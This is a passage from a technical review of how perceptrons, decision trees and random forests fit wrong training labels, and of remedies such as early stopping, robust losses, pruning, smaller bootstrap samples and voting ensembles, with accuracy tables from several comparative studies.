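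Choosing when to stop training normally takes validation data, which may have wrong labels too. If those errors are random, they don't change the expected ranking of epochs, or of any other set of hypotheses, but the measured ranking can still be wrong by chance. A comparison of two epochs depends only on the validation examples for which their predictions differ. Suppose there are two classes, 40 percent of labels are wrong, and the epochs' predictions differ on 5 percent of cases, with the better epoch right on all of them. With 1,000 validation examples, about 50 labels decide the comparison, and the worse epoch scores higher about 6 percent of the time. With 200 examples, ten labels decide it, and the worse epoch scores higher 17 percent of the time and ties another 20 percent. Labels with random errors can therefore be used for early stopping if there are enough of them. If the errors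 depend on the features or classes, a network that has learned them may score higher on the validation set.

Some rules for stopping training early need no validation data. Label Wave, published in 2024, counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next and stops at the first low point of the smoothed count. Waiting for the training loss to level off is much less safe, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes found that waiting for the loss to level off and training to the end both gave accuracy 12 to 66 points below that of the best epoch. They also tried stopping when a measure of moderately confident predictions peaked. This did about as well as established rules when up to 40 percent of the labels were wrong, but much worse from 60 percent.

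### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. When many examples use a weight, their combined push restores what it loses, but a weight used by only one example gets only that example's push. Suppose the group above has 1,000 examples and the decay rate is λ. The weight on an example's own features settles where decay balances the push, at no more than 1/(1,000λ). With λ = 0.01, that limit is 0.1, while the shared weight settles near 1.3 and gives class A a probability of 79 percent, so a wrong label cannot reverse the prediction. With λ = 0.0001, the limit rises to 10, and a wrong label can easily reverse it.

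Strong weight decay prevents a network from learning a real exception supported by one example just as effectively as it prevents it from fitting a wrong label. Weak decay often fails to prevent memorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, perceptrons and Inception networks with weight decay still fitted random labels perfectly, although AlexNet, an older image network, did not. With the true labels, decay raised the three-layer perceptron's test accuracy by only about one percentage point.

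Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each update, which makes it harder for the network to store a label in just a few units. Arpit and colleagues tested how much dropout and other such techniques could reduce the fitting of random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real ones. Dropout did best, especially when combined with training on inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. Dropout mainly slowed memorisation, so a network trained for long enough may still fit many wrong labels.

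Label smoothing changes the target for the recorded class from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K, and the target for each of the other K − 1 classes from 0 to ε/K. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. An example's contribution then reaches zero when the network gives the recorded class a probability of 90 percent, so the scores no longer have to grow without limit. In the group above, the shared pattern settles at 74 percent rather than 80. A wrong label still contributes four times as much as a correct one there, and the recorded class still has the highest target. Smoothing limits confidence in a memorised label, but a network with enough capacity can still memorise it.

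Rolnick and colleagues showed that if each update averaged over every possible random label, the loss would be the same as cross-entropy on clean labels with label smoothing. When they trained a network on this averaged loss, more noise did not lower its accuracy on MNIST. With an actual noisy data set, larger batches gave higher accuracy, probably because more of the random contributions cancelled out within each batch. The harm came from the particular errors in a finite sample, and smoothing does not remove those errors.

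### Losses that limit the effect of a label

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it pushes up the recorded class's score most strongly when the network gives that class a probability p close to zero. A network typically does this for a wrong label once it has learned the main patterns. Other losses push less in that situation. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) describe several in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, and differentiating each formula shows how that loss affects the recorded class's score. Mean absolute error is written here as 1 − p, without a constant factor.

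| Loss | Formula | Push at p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − p^q)/q | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise-zero, cutoff 20% | 0 up to the cutoff, then −log p | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Blurry, γ = 1 | −p^γ log p | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

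Mean absolute error is a symmetric loss, meaning that its sum over all K possible labels is constant. If a share e of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss on the noisy labels equals a constant plus 1 − eK/(K − 1) times the loss on the correct labels. As long as that factor is positive, the same predictions minimise both losses. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that a wider class, the asymmetric losses, also tolerates noise when correct labels dominate.

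This guarantee applies to the average over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that can fit every label can also bring mean absolute error to zero by memorising the wrong ones. In practice, much of the protection comes from slower memorisation, but the network also learns more slowly from correct labels. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10 percent, and at that point the gradient of mean absolute error is a tenth of that of cross-entropy. Such a network would learn nothing from the piecewise-zero loss with a 20 percent cutoff. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore start with cross-entropy, and they found that switching to the piecewise-zero loss after one epoch worked best. Even after the switch, the loss can ignore a correctly labelled example because it is hard to learn.

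Researchers have recently looked for losses between these extremes. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) relaxes the symmetry condition by limiting a quantity called the variation ratio. When this ratio is at its minimum of 1, the loss is a rescaled mean absolute error. Larger ratios make training easier but the loss less symmetric. Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed that essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike is a linear function of the scores. They combined it with mean absolute error and got promising results on random, class-dependent and natural noise. Pellegrino and colleagues found that the piecewise-zero and blurry losses beat earlier robust losses in nearly all their tests with 10 to 40 percent noise. They scored the losses mainly by how well the trained networks helped to detect label errors, so those tests are weaker evidence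 about the accuracy of a final classifier.

### Training on the examples with small losses

Since networks usually fit correct labels first, an example whose loss stays small is probably labelled correctly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this the small-loss hypothesis and describes it as the basis of many methods for noisy labels. Small-loss selection updates the network using only the low-loss examples.

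A single network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each learns from the examples on which the other has a small loss. The user has to decide what share of examples to drop, which requires estimating the noise rate. Liu and colleagues point out that the selected examples tend to be easy ones that the network already predicts well, so they contribute little to learning and may not be varied enough for good accuracy on new cases.

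Selection also has to begin early. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image network on training labels of which 39.4 percent were wrong. The network's predictions differed from 39.5 percent of those labels after two epochs, but from only 0.6 percent after 40.

Liu and colleagues' own method keeps all the examples. It stores a running record of the network's predictions and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with them. For a mislabelled example, this term pulls the network towards the class it predicted early in training, which offsets the push from the wrong label. For a correctly labelled example, the term maintains the example's contribution to training, which would otherwise fade. With 40 percent of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, a network trained with plain cross-entropy memorised the errors, and the added term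 prevented this. The method relies on correct early predictions, so it offers little protection against errors that the network learns as a pattern.

### The perceptron in the 54-data-set study

Smith and Martinez used Weka, a collection of machine-learning programs. They state that they ran 20 of its learners with default parameters to choose a diverse set, which included the multilayer perceptron. They probably kept those settings when they compared accuracy. Weka's reference page for *MultilayerPerceptron* lists defaults of 500 epochs, a learning rate of 0.3 and a validation set of 0 percent, which means no validation set according to Pentaho's documentation of the same program. The perceptron therefore very probably trained for all 500 epochs without early stopping. Weka lists no weight decay or dropout option for it.

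The perceptron did have one restraint that is not obvious from its settings. Labels that it confidently contradicted had less effect on its updates, much as they do under mean absolute error. Smith and Martinez give the error term in these updates as (t − o)f′(net), where t is the target, o the output and f′(net) the slope of the unit's activation function. SciJava's *Class MultilayerPerceptron* describes the units as sigmoid, so the slope is o(1 − o). If the output for the recorded class is 0.01, the term is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

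That was not enough to keep it ahead of the other learners. By default, Weka gives the network one hidden layer with half as many units as there are features and classes together. The ionosphere data, one of the 54 sets, has 34 features and two classes, so the network has 18 hidden units and 668 weights for about 234 training examples. That is probably enough to memorise many labels in 500 epochs. Smith and Martinez did not measure memorisation, so it is unknown how much of the perceptron's nine-point loss early stopping could have prevented.

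Work on newer networks for tabular data also suggests that the setting matters. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, take these networks' heavy reliance on early stopping as a hint that the labels in tabular data are noisy. On four data sets with numerical targets, they found that a plain perceptron fell furthest behind boosted decision trees (trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones) on the cases with the most uncertain targets.

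Early stopping would have been difficult on the smallest data sets in the 2014 study. Holding back a fifth of the ionosphere training examples, for instance, would leave 47 for validation. If two epochs differed on 5 percent of those cases, the choice between them would depend on two or three labels, some of which might be wrong.

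## How trees and random forests come to fit wrong labels, and what restrains them

A decision tree fits labels by dividing the training examples into smaller and smaller groups, rather than by adjusting weights. If it continues until each group contains only one class, it fits every label in the training set, right or wrong.

### How noise hides a good split

At each node, the algorithm chooses the test that best separates the classes. A common measure of how mixed the classes are is the Gini impurity, 2pq, where p and q are the shares of the two classes at the node. It is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 0.5 when the classes are equally common. A test's gain is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two groups the test produces, weighted by their sizes.

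Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, worked out how random two-class noise affects this gain. Noise at rate e turns the share p into (1 − 2e)p + e, and q changes in the same way. Multiplying the two gives

noisy impurity = (1 − 2e)² × 2pq + 2e(1 − e).

The last term is the same for every group, so it cancels out of the gain:

noisy gain = (1 − 2e)² × clean gain.

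Noise multiplies every gain by the same factor, 0.36 at 20 percent noise and 0.04 at 40 percent. With unlimited data, the test that is best on correct labels therefore still has the largest gain.

In a small node, a useless test can look better than a useful one by chance. A test unrelated to the classes still shows some gain, because it rarely divides the labels exactly evenly. If the classes are equally common, the best of 20 independent useless tests typically has a gain of about 0.1 in a node with 20 examples, 0.01 with 200 and 0.001 with 2,000. A test that separates the true classes perfectly has a gain of 0.5 on clean labels, but only about 0.18 at 20 percent noise and 0.02 at 40 percent. At 40 percent noise, the algorithm will usually find the perfect test in a node with 200 examples and miss it in one with 20. Each split leaves fewer examples for the next one, so the choices become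 less reliable further down the tree.

C4.5 and Weka's random forest measure impurity by entropy instead, which does not have this exact property. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which the order of two tests' gains reverses at 40 percent noise, even with unlimited data. They add that such cases seem unusual, since the best test stayed the same in many simulations.

### When a whole tree is robust

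Ghosh and colleagues extended the result to whole trees. For two classes, random noise and unlimited data at every node, they proved that

- the test with the largest gain on clean labels also has the largest gain on noisy labels, for Gini impurity and two other common measures, as long as e is not exactly one half;
- the majority class in a leaf stays the same if e is below one half.

The algorithm therefore grows the same tree from noisy labels as from clean ones if it stops splitting at a fixed depth, at a minimum number of examples, or when no test has a positive gain. The result for leaves also holds for errors that depend on the features, as long as the error rate is below one half everywhere and all the true labels in the leaf agree.

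The important condition is the number of examples at each node. A large training set is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues showed that a leaf keeps its majority class with probability at least 1 − δ if it contains

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2e)²)

examples, where ρ is the difference between the two classes' shares when the labels are clean. For a leaf with only one true class and a probability of 95 percent, that is 17 examples at 20 percent noise and 150 at 40 percent. These are cautious figures, since a vote of five labels already fails only 5.8 percent of the time at 20 percent noise. But a fully grown tree has many leaves with just one or two examples, so it violates the condition however large the training set is.

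Ghosh and colleagues tested decision trees on noisily labeled points from a two-by-two checkerboard. With 20,000 training examples, trees with very small leaves were not robust, but requiring at least 50 examples per leaf was enough to cope with 30 percent noise. In another test on the same pattern, a tree needed about 400 examples to reach 95 percent accuracy at 20 percent noise and about 4,000 at 40 percent. This roughly tenfold increase is close to the ninefold increase predicted by the factor 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the noise rate.

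Without a minimum leaf size, a tree behaves much like a learner that copies the label of one similar example. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, grew full trees on a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Accuracy fell from 100 percent with clean labels to 78 percent with 20 percent of the labels wrong and 59 percent with 40 percent wrong, close to the 80 and 60 percent that copying single labels would give.

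### Pruning in C4.5 and RIPPER

C4.5 prunes a tree by merging leaves if it estimates that the simpler tree would make fewer errors on new cases. It estimates this from the training data, without a separate validation set. For a leaf that gets E of its N training examples wrong, C4.5 uses a plausible upper limit on the true error rate, by default the rate at which E or fewer errors would occur only 25 percent of the time. For a leaf with no training errors, this limit is 1 − 0.25^(1/N), which is high when N is small.

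Ross Quinlan's 1993 book on C4.5 gives an example with three leaves and no training errors. The two larger leaves share one class, here called A, and the third holds a single example of another class, here called B.

| Leaf | Examples | Training errors | Estimated error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 6 | 0 | 20.6% | 1.2 |
| Class A | 9 | 0 | 14.3% | 1.3 |
| Class B | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.8 |
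| All three leaves | 16 | 0 | – | 3.3 |
| One merged leaf, class A | 16 | 1 | 15.7% | 2.5 |

The merged leaf has the lower estimate, so C4.5 replaces the three leaves with it and predicts A for everything. The calculation uses only counts, so C4.5 makes the same replacement whether the lone B is an error or the only example of a real exception.

If the third leaf had two B examples, the estimates would be about 3.5 errors for the separate leaves and 3.7 for the merged one, so pruning would keep the split. Pruning can therefore miss two wrong labels that happen to be close together. At 20 percent noise, a group of 17 examples contains more than three wrong labels on average, so this will happen often. This may help explain why Weiss and Hirsh found that a minimum of 20 examples per node worked better than C4.5's usual pruning at 30 percent noise. In lecture slides on pruning, Matteucci (2015)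 calls the method's statistical assumptions shaky because the estimate comes from the same data that shaped the tree.

RIPPER holds back a third of the training data and prunes each rule on those examples. Suppose it has added conditions to a rule to single out one A example wrongly labelled B. At 20 percent noise, only about one in five of the held-back examples that match the rule will also be labelled B, so the rule will perform poorly on them. This check is weak for very specific rules, which may match no held-back examples, and holding data back leaves fewer examples for growing rules.

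### How a wrong label gets into most of the trees

The trees in a standard random forest are fully grown and unpruned, so each one fits nearly all the labels in its bootstrap sample. That sample consists of n random draws with replacement from the n training examples, so it includes a given example with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63.2 percent for large n. Almost two thirds of the trees therefore learn any given wrong label. When the forest classifies the mislabelled example, these trees outvote the rest and the forest returns the wrong label.

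The effect on other cases depends on how the trees differ. In a simplified forest, each tree copies the label of the most similar example in its own sample. If a sample includes each training example with probability q, the most similar one determines a share q of the votes, the next q(1 − q), the third q(1 − q)², and so on. For standard bootstrap samples, these shares are 63, 23 and 9 percent. With 63 percent of the votes, the most similar example's label always wins, so the forest errs whenever that label is wrong, just as a single model that copied the most similar example's label would.

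Smaller samples change this. If each sample contains r times as many draws as the training set has examples, then

q = 1 − exp(−r),

which falls below one half when r is less than about 0.69. At r = 0.4, the shares are 33, 22, 15 and 10 percent, and the labels of other similar examples can outvote a wrong one. With 20 percent of labels wrong, the simplified forest's error falls from 20 to about 7 percent, close to that of a plain vote of five.

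Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2015), in *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise*, tested the effect of training each tree on a smaller sample, using 25 data sets. They built random forests and bagging ensembles of 500 full trees each. Bagging also uses bootstrap samples, but lets every split consider all the features. When they changed a label to add noise, the new label always differed from the original. The table shows the number of data sets on which a smaller sample was significantly better or worse than a full-sized one.

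| Sample size | Chance of including an example | Bagging, no noise (better / worse) | Bagging, 20% noise | Forest, no noise | Forest, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9 / 11 | 20 / 3 | 1 / 23 | 8 / 11 |
| 20% | 18.1% | 15 / 7 | 21 / 3 | 1 / 21 | 11 / 9 |
| 40% | 33.0% | 13 / 4 | 18 / 1 | 2 / 9 | 9 / 6 |
| 60% | 45.1% | 13 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 5 / 8 | 6 / 3 |
| 80% | 55.1% | 1 / 1 | 9 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

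Smaller samples clearly helped bagging, and helped more as noise rose. In forests, they usually hurt when no noise was injected and had mixed effects at 20 percent noise, where average ranks did not differ significantly between sample sizes. Sabzevari and colleagues suggest that forests have less to gain because their trees are already diverse. Each split considers only some of the features, so a training example shares a leaf with different cases in different trees. A wrong label can therefore be in 63 percent of the samples and still decide far fewer than 63 percent of the votes on a new case. Very small samples also keep the ensemble from fitting small, real pockets of a class, for the same reason that they keep it from fitting isolated errors.

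When no noise is added, the sampling scheme makes little difference to accuracy. Le and Park (2026), in *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling*, compared forests on 15 data sets. Average accuracy was 92.1 percent with bootstrap samples, 92.2 percent with samples of 63.2 percent of the data drawn without replacement, and 91.9 percent when every tree used all the data. The first two kinds of sample contain about the same number of distinct examples, and *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016) also found that they perform about equally well in simulations. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) notes that most proofs assume each tree's share of the training set shrinks toward zero as the set grows, so they don't cover the standard bootstrap.

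### Number of trees, leaf size, depth and features per split

Adding trees removes the part of the error that comes from random differences between them. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of N trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. This term matters more under noise, because wrong labels bring many votes close to a tie. Suppose that, for some case, 60 percent of all the trees the algorithm could grow from the training set would predict the right class. A vote of ten trees is then right 73 percent of the time (counting ties as half right), and a vote of 100 trees is right 98 percent of the time. On a credit data set, Sabzevari and colleagues found that about 50 trees were enough for bagging without noise, but more were needed as they added wrong labels.

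If only 40 percent of those trees would classify a case correctly, adding trees makes the forest more likely to be wrong about it. All the trees learn from the same recorded labels, so voting cannot recover information that those labels have lost. When most of the labels around a case are wrong by chance, most bootstrap samples will contain the same false majority. At 40 percent noise, at least three of the five nearest labels are wrong about a third of the time. Voting also cannot correct errors that follow a pattern, because every tree can learn the pattern.

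Voting among trees repairs much more of the damage from wrong labels in some cases than in others. Wilton and Ye tested fully grown single trees and forests of 100 such trees on two-class versions of six data sets. The results below use Gini impurity, and the noise rates are effective rates.

| Data set | Single tree, 20% noise | Forest, no noise | Forest, 20% noise | Forest, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
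| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74.6% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 64.5% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 75.1% |
| Network traffic | 73.0% | 87.1% | 84.9% | 70.6% |
| Forest cover type | 75.4% | 97.8% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Mushrooms | 77.9% | 100% | 86.0% | 62.9% |

At 20 percent noise, the forest lost half a point on the digits and 14 points on the mushrooms. One likely reason for the difference is that the images and posts have hundreds or thousands of features that each carry a little information, so different trees isolate the same mislabelled example in different ways. The mushroom and cover-type data have 112 and 54 features, and a few strongly predictive ones may make the trees more alike. The network data do not fit this explanation well, since they have only 39 features and the forest lost just two points. In *Robustness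 of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60 percent of labels had been flipped.

Larger leaves make each tree average over more labels before the forest votes. Ghosh and colleagues required at least 50 examples per leaf in forests of 100 trees on six real two-class data sets. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 points at 20 percent noise and 4.7 points at 40 percent. On a German credit data set, however, accuracy stayed at about 69 percent at every noise level because the forest had learned almost nothing. Always predicting the larger class, which holds 70 percent of the examples, would have been about as accurate. A single tree with the same minimum leaf size reached 72 percent on clean labels.

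Limiting depth is a less direct way to get larger leaves. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so with 1,000 examples each leaf holds at least 31 on average, but some can still hold only one. Tree size still matters when many trees vote. In a regression example in *When does Subagging Work?* (2024), averaging large trees grown on subsamples gave a larger error than using a single tree of the best size.

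The number of features that each split may consider involves a trade-off, which Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, expressed as a limit on a forest's error. As Le and Park state it,

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²,

where ρ is the average correlation between trees and s, their strength, is the average margin by which their votes favour the right class. Considering fewer features lowers the correlation but can also weaken the trees. With one informative feature among 17, as in Nikolaou's experiment, a split that considers five random features has the informative one available only 29 percent of the time. Otherwise the tree splits on an irrelevant feature and has to look for the real pattern again among fewer examples. Label noise makes that search harder.

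### Forests designed for noisy labels

Wilton and Ye changed how trees choose their splits, starting from the share of examples a node would misclassify if it predicted its majority class. Suppose a node has ten examples, ordered along a feature, and the fourth is labelled B while the rest are labelled A. A cut just after the B has a Gini gain of 0.03, so an ordinary tree makes the cut and isolates the B with the next one. But one example is misclassified both before and after the first cut, so a tree that counts only misclassifications stops without cutting, and the leaf predicts A.

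Such a tree can also stop before it finds a real pattern that takes two tests to reveal. On clean cover-type data, forests that used this rule reached 79.0 percent accuracy, while Gini forests reached 97.8 percent. Wilton and Ye therefore designed the negative exponential loss, which can be adjusted between this cautious rule and one closer to Gini. They chose the setting by measuring accuracy on a fifth of the noisy training labels.

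At 40 percent noise, the adjustable loss raised the forest's accuracy from 66.2 to 78.8 percent on the two-class cover-type data and from 62.9 to 98.2 percent on the mushrooms. It added less than one point on the newsgroup posts, and it lowered accuracy by about two points on the network data at 20 percent noise. The gain was also small, from 88.1 to 89.2 percent, when the cover-type data kept their original seven classes. That fits the earlier calculation, in which noise shrinks the gaps between hypotheses much less when there are more classes.

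Credal trees are cautious in a different way, because they treat the class shares in a small group as uncertain. *Increasing diversity in Random Forest learning algorithm via imprecise probabilities*, by Abellán, Mantas and colleagues, describes a split rule that in effect adds s imaginary examples to each group, giving them to the rarest class first. With s = 1, a group with two examples of one class and none of the other counts as two to one, while the class shares in a group of 200 hardly change.

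In one of their examples, a node has nine cases of one class and four of the other. A test splits them into three groups, with class counts of 2 and 2, 5 and 2, and 2 and 0. The ordinary information gain, the reduction in entropy, is 0.08, so an ordinary tree makes the split. With s = 1, the credal tree's gain is −0.016. The other available test also has a negative gain, so the credal tree stops splitting there. Larger values of s make the tree stop sooner.

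Abellán and colleagues compared Weka's random forest with two credal versions on 100 data sets, using 100 trees in each forest. One version fixed the parameter s at 1, and the other drew a value between 1 and 3.5 for each tree, which also made the trees more varied. When the researchers corrupted a label, they always replaced it with a different one.

| Wrong labels added | Random forest | Credal forest, s = 1 | Credal forest, random s |
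|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 76.7% |

The version with random s gained one point without added noise and four points at 30 percent noise. It still lost more than eight points between those two levels, so the new split rule offset only part of the damage. The advantage of this version is that the user doesn't need to know the noise rate.

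### The forest in the 54-data-set study

Smith and Martinez probably used Weka's default settings for the random forest, as they did for the perceptron. In releases from around 2013, the default was ten trees with no depth limit and leaves as small as one example. According to Abellán and colleagues, Weka's forest does not prune its trees, and the number of features it considers at each split is log₂(number of features) + 1, rounded down, which is six for the 34 features of the ionosphere data.

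These settings give little protection against wrong labels. Single-example leaves reproduce wrong labels, full-sized bootstrap samples put each error into most of the trees, and ten votes are too few to decide close cases reliably. The small number of trees therefore probably caused some of the forest's loss of about nine points at the 20 percent noise level. Abellán and colleagues' ordinary forests, with 100 trees but otherwise Weka's defaults, lost 6.3 points at an effective rate of 20 percent. The two experiments used different data sets, so comparing their losses shows only roughly how much 90 more trees would have reduced the loss. A larger minimum leaf size might have helped more on the bigger data sets. The ionosphere data had only about 234 training examples, so a minimum of 50 per leaf would have limited each tree to at most four leaves.

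## What comparisons of learners have found

The 2014 result may be due more to default settings than to the forests and neural networks themselves. Other comparisons used different settings, data and measures, and forests rank among the most robust learners in some of them.

### The 2014 comparison in full

Smith and Martinez took their 54 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. A few have more than 10,000 examples, but 37 have about 1,000 or fewer. The table gives each learner's average accuracy without any cleaning. The last two columns give the relative loss of accuracy, calculated from these averages.

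| Learner | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Relative loss at 20% | Relative loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 81.67 | 77.53 | 72.41 | 67.41 | 60.81 | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Random forest | 81.18 | 77.97 | 72.93 | 67.07 | 59.81 | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 79.37 | 77.93 | 74.76 | 70.32 | 62.94 | 5.8% | 20.7% |
| C4.5 | 79.31 | 77.07 | 74.47 | 69.89 | 63.31 | 6.1% | 20.2% |
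| RIPPER | 78.35 | 76.41 | 73.54 | 69.94 | 65.07 | 6.1% | 16.9% |

RIPPER ranked last on the original labels and first at 40 percent noise, while the forest fell from second place to last place. At 10 percent noise, less than two points separated all five learners, and the forest was still marginally ahead. If accuracy changed steadily between the measured levels, the forest fell behind 5-nearest-neighbour at about 10 percent noise, C4.5 at 14 percent and RIPPER at 17 percent. The perceptron fell behind each of these three at a slightly lower noise level than the forest did.

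Most of the perceptron's extra losses came at noise levels below 20 percent. It lost 9.3 points between zero and 20 percent noise, about twice as much as C4.5 or 5-nearest-neighbour, and 11.6 points between 20 and 40 percent, about the same as those two. The earlier calculation gave a similar pattern for copying one label and voting among five. The forest lost more than the others in the upper range too, at 13.1 points.

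RIPPER lost only 8.5 points between 20 and 40 percent noise, perhaps because it was assigning more cases to the most common class rather than still finding the real patterns. It writes rules for the rarer classes first, and any case that no rule covers goes to the most common class by default. When noise makes rules fail on the held-back examples, RIPPER keeps fewer rules, so more cases get the default, which is often right if one class is much larger than the others.

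Smith and Martinez tested whether cleaning significantly changed each learner's accuracy, but not whether the learners differed significantly from one another. The half-point gap between the perceptron and the forest on the original labels is therefore little evidence that either is better. The five-point gap between RIPPER and the forest at 40 percent noise is stronger evidence, but it is an average over 54 data sets, and the order may have been different on many of them.

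Smith and Martinez probably excluded the original label when they chose replacement labels, because their forest lost 8.3 points at a nominal 20 percent noise in the 2014 study. If a replacement could equal the original, only about 10 percent of the labels in the two-class data sets would really have been wrong, and so large a loss would be surprising. In the experiment by Abellán and colleagues, where a replacement could not equal the original, forests lost about two points at 10 percent noise and six at 20 percent. The smaller forest and the different data sets could account for some of the difference between the studies.

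### A vote among different learners

Smith and Martinez also let several learners vote, again without cleaning the data. Their larger ensemble had nine members: the five learners above, naive Bayes, a second rule learner and two more methods that rely on similar examples. (Naive Bayes estimates how each feature is distributed within each class and treats the features as independent.) They chose the nine by grouping 20 candidate algorithms that tended to make the same predictions and taking one from each group.

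This ensemble was 83.4 percent accurate on the original labels and 72.0 percent accurate at 40 percent noise. It beat every individual learner at both levels, and its relative loss of 13.6 percent was smaller than RIPPER's, so it was both the most accurate and the most robust classifier in the comparison without cleaning. A vote among only the perceptron, the forest and 5-nearest-neighbour was almost as accurate on the original labels, at 82.6 percent, but fell to 64.9 percent at 40 percent noise.

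A cluster of wrong labels can cause most of the trees in a forest to make the same mistakes. The same cluster affects a rule learner, naive Bayes and a perceptron differently, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide. The larger ensemble also included more learners that are individually robust, which may matter as much as the differences between them.

Sáez, Galar and colleagues (2013), in *Tackling the problem of classification with noisy data using Multiple Classifier Systems*, studied how robustness depends on which learners vote together. They used 40 data sets and replaced up to 50 percent of the training labels with different ones. They compared single learners with votes among those learners and with bagged C4.5 trees. The single learners were C4.5, nearest-neighbour methods and a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the closest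 examples. Only a few examples near the boundary determine its position, so one wrong label there can move it. The losses in the table are averaged across the data sets.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | Relative loss at 20% | Relative loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 83.25 | 76.55 | 70.69 | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| C4.5 | 82.96 | 79.97 | 74.51 | 3.8% | 10.5% |
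| 1-nearest-neighbour | 81.42 | 71.22 | 61.00 | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 82.32 | 80.09 | 75.09 | 2.6% | 8.3% |
| Vote of the support vector machine, C4.5 and 1-nearest-neighbour | 85.42 | 80.09 | 73.20 | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Vote of the support vector machine, C4.5 and 5-nearest-neighbour | 85.52 | 82.69 | 77.56 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Bagged C4.5 | 85.18 | 83.58 | 78.85 | 1.9% | 7.6% |

The two voting ensembles in the table differ in only one member, and they were equally accurate on the original labels. At 40 percent noise, the accuracy of the ensemble that included the 1-nearest-neighbour method was more than four points lower. Voting alone does not make an ensemble robust, because with only three voters, one vulnerable member can often turn a majority the wrong way.

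Without added noise, bagged C4.5 was within half a point of the best classifier, and at 20 and 40 percent noise it was the most accurate. Sáez and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than a single C4.5 tree at every noise level. They did not test a random forest, but bagged C4.5 is similar, and it has an advantage here because C4.5 prunes each tree before the vote. Pruning removes isolated errors that would otherwise affect most of the trees, and voting then reduces the chance errors that remain in individual trees.

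Bagging's advantage over a single tree depended on the errors being scattered. Sáez and colleagues also tested relabelling examples of the largest class as the second largest. At the 40 percent level, bagged C4.5 then had a relative loss of 13.1 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for a single tree.

### Forests at the top and at the bottom

Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data*, recommend random forests for software data regardless of its quality. They compared 11 learners on seven data sets from NASA software projects. The task was to predict whether a program module was prone to faults, using 13 measurements of its code. About 12.6 percent of the modules were fault-prone.

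Folleco and colleagues cleaned the data sets before adding noise. They then flipped training labels and varied the share of flips that came from the fault-prone class. They also corrupted up to seven of the most predictive features, but which labels they flipped affected how the learners compared much more. They trained more than five million models, with 100 trees in each forest.

Two of the four measures Folleco and colleagues used are enough to show what happened. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fault-prone module a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. It depends only on how the classifier ranks the modules. The F-measure is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, and Folleco and colleagues classified a module as fault-prone if its score exceeded 0.5. It combines the share of modules classified as fault-prone that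 really are with the share of fault-prone modules that the classifier finds. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Learner | AUC, 10% level | AUC, 40% level | F-measure, 10% level | F-measure, 40% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.921 | 0.589 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.556 |
| Perceptron | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.850 | 0.523 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.780 | 0.701 |
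| RIPPER | 0.943 | 0.810 | 0.905 | 0.660 |
| C4.5 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.892 | 0.581 |

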